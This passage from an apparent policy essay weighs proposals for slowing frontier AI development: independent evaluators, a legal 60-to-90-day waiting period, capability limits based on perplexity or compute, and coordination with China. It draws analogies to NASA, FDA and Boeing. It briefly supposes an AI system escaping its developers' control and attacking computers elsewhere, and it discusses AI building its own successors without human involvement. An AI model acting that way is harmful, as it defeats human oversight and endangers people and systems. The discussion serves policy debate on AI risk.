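Companies may also come to treat smaller incidents as normal. Amodei warns that people could easily dismiss the Hugging Face attack because nobody was hurt. NASA's managers made the same mistake with foam strikes on the shuttle. Each incident that ends without serious harm will make that mistake more tempting.

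### Outside evaluators

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody will see the day pretraining starts. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some banks have regulators working alongside their staff. Such evaluators could confirm both dates and tell a rival that a pause was real. In the race models described earlier, knowing this usually makes it easier for both companies to stop.

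Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are not providing all of it, because they have trade secrets to protect and find the arrangement expensive and inconvenient. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain an unwilling company, which could easily write one that technically complied with the law.

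People who see a danger also can't always stop it. NASA kept its deadline for the space station despite a warning from an outside task force. Many Boeing employees who acted for the FAA felt undue influence. AI evaluators who need a company's goodwill to keep their access could come under similar pressure. They would be far more useful if they reported to an agency that could halt a training run.

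### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants the law to extend a wait like Anthropic's 14 days to every frontier company. Initially, no one could use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the period, and safety work would be exempt. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, known as full recursive self-improvement.

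This proposal most resembles the FDA's two-month rule for vaccines. Anyone with access can count the days, the proposed rule would bind American competitors equally, and AI developers, unlike Thiokol's engineers, would not have to prove a danger in order to wait. The proposal also addresses a legal problem. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

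The rule is weaker than the FDA's in other ways. The FDA based its two months on how soon vaccine reactions usually appear. Amodei's "perhaps 60 to 90 days" seems more like a reasonable guess, since nobody knows how long a dangerous tendency in a model takes to show itself. Someone would also have to decide which models are significantly more capable and which research counts as safety work, and under Anthropic's own version, Anthropic makes those decisions. The same experiment might advance both safety and capability by making a model easier to steer and therefore more useful.

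Lifland's model suggests that if the legal rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He supports the rule and would like it to be longer. On these estimates, the United States could adopt the rule and keep most of its lead over China if that lead is closer to twelve months than six.

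Critics suspect that the leading companies want such rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are aimed at companies with many lawyers, the incumbents write them and shut others out. He also argues that Amodei has no answer to who would keep the regulator honest. Self-interested support does not make a rule bad, however. Some of the vaccine companies that supported the FDA's standard also had little to lose by it. A waiting period might even favour followers. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, a company that is catching up could use its newest model at once while the leader waited. The effect would depend on how the rule was drafted, and the leading companies would no doubt take part in drafting it.

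### Capability limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both propose that developers should not pass certain levels of capability until their safeguards are good enough. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had set out a similar scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. The burden of proof would fall on the company that wants to go ahead, as it did for vaccines.

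The levels are hard to set. Amodei gives no values and would leave them to a qualified agency, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

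OpenAI's proposal to base safety limits on perplexity is more than a gesture, because it uses the company's own figures and publishing them helped its competitors. But perplexity describes only pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Companies also test on different data and divide text up differently, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's scores come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses and has not set a first limit or a date. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded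 that OpenAI's plan was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

A crude limit can help if people agree on it beforehand. NASA postponed Challenger's last launch by a day because crosswinds exceeded a written limit. It had no limit for cold O-rings, and AI developers have no limits for nearly all the risks that worry them. A limit that stopped some dangerous models and a few harmless ones might be better than arguing over each model at the last minute.

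Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure. Gan's illustrative calculation, described earlier, supports the idea. A computing limit would slow safe and dangerous research alike. Amodei's version would hold back only models whose safeguards had fallen behind, but it needs a regulator who can judge whether they have. Lifland thinks such judgements will be contested whatever the procedure, but would still rather let the government block a model than trust the companies to weigh the risks. A regulator with that power may not use it, however, as when the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash.

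### Other countries

Proposals that rely on American law would not bind AI companies in other countries. American regulators likewise could not stop Russia from registering its Sputnik V vaccine early. But a bad vaccine given in Moscow would not have harmed anyone in Chicago, whereas an AI system that escaped its developers' control in one country could attack computers anywhere.

The extra year or two Amodei would like is at least as long as the whole lead of 6 to 12 months that he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. He proposes seeking an agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips and American data centres to prolong the lead. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but does not slow AI development.

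Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, longer than any lead would last. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks an authoritarian state might develop powerful AI first.

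They disagree partly about what Chinese developers would do while the Americans waited. thezvi thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggests that Chinese companies have depended on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and are falling behind now that American companies have made this harder. If so, an American pause would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. If Chinese developers can advance without American models to learn from, each month of an American pause would shorten the lead by about a month.
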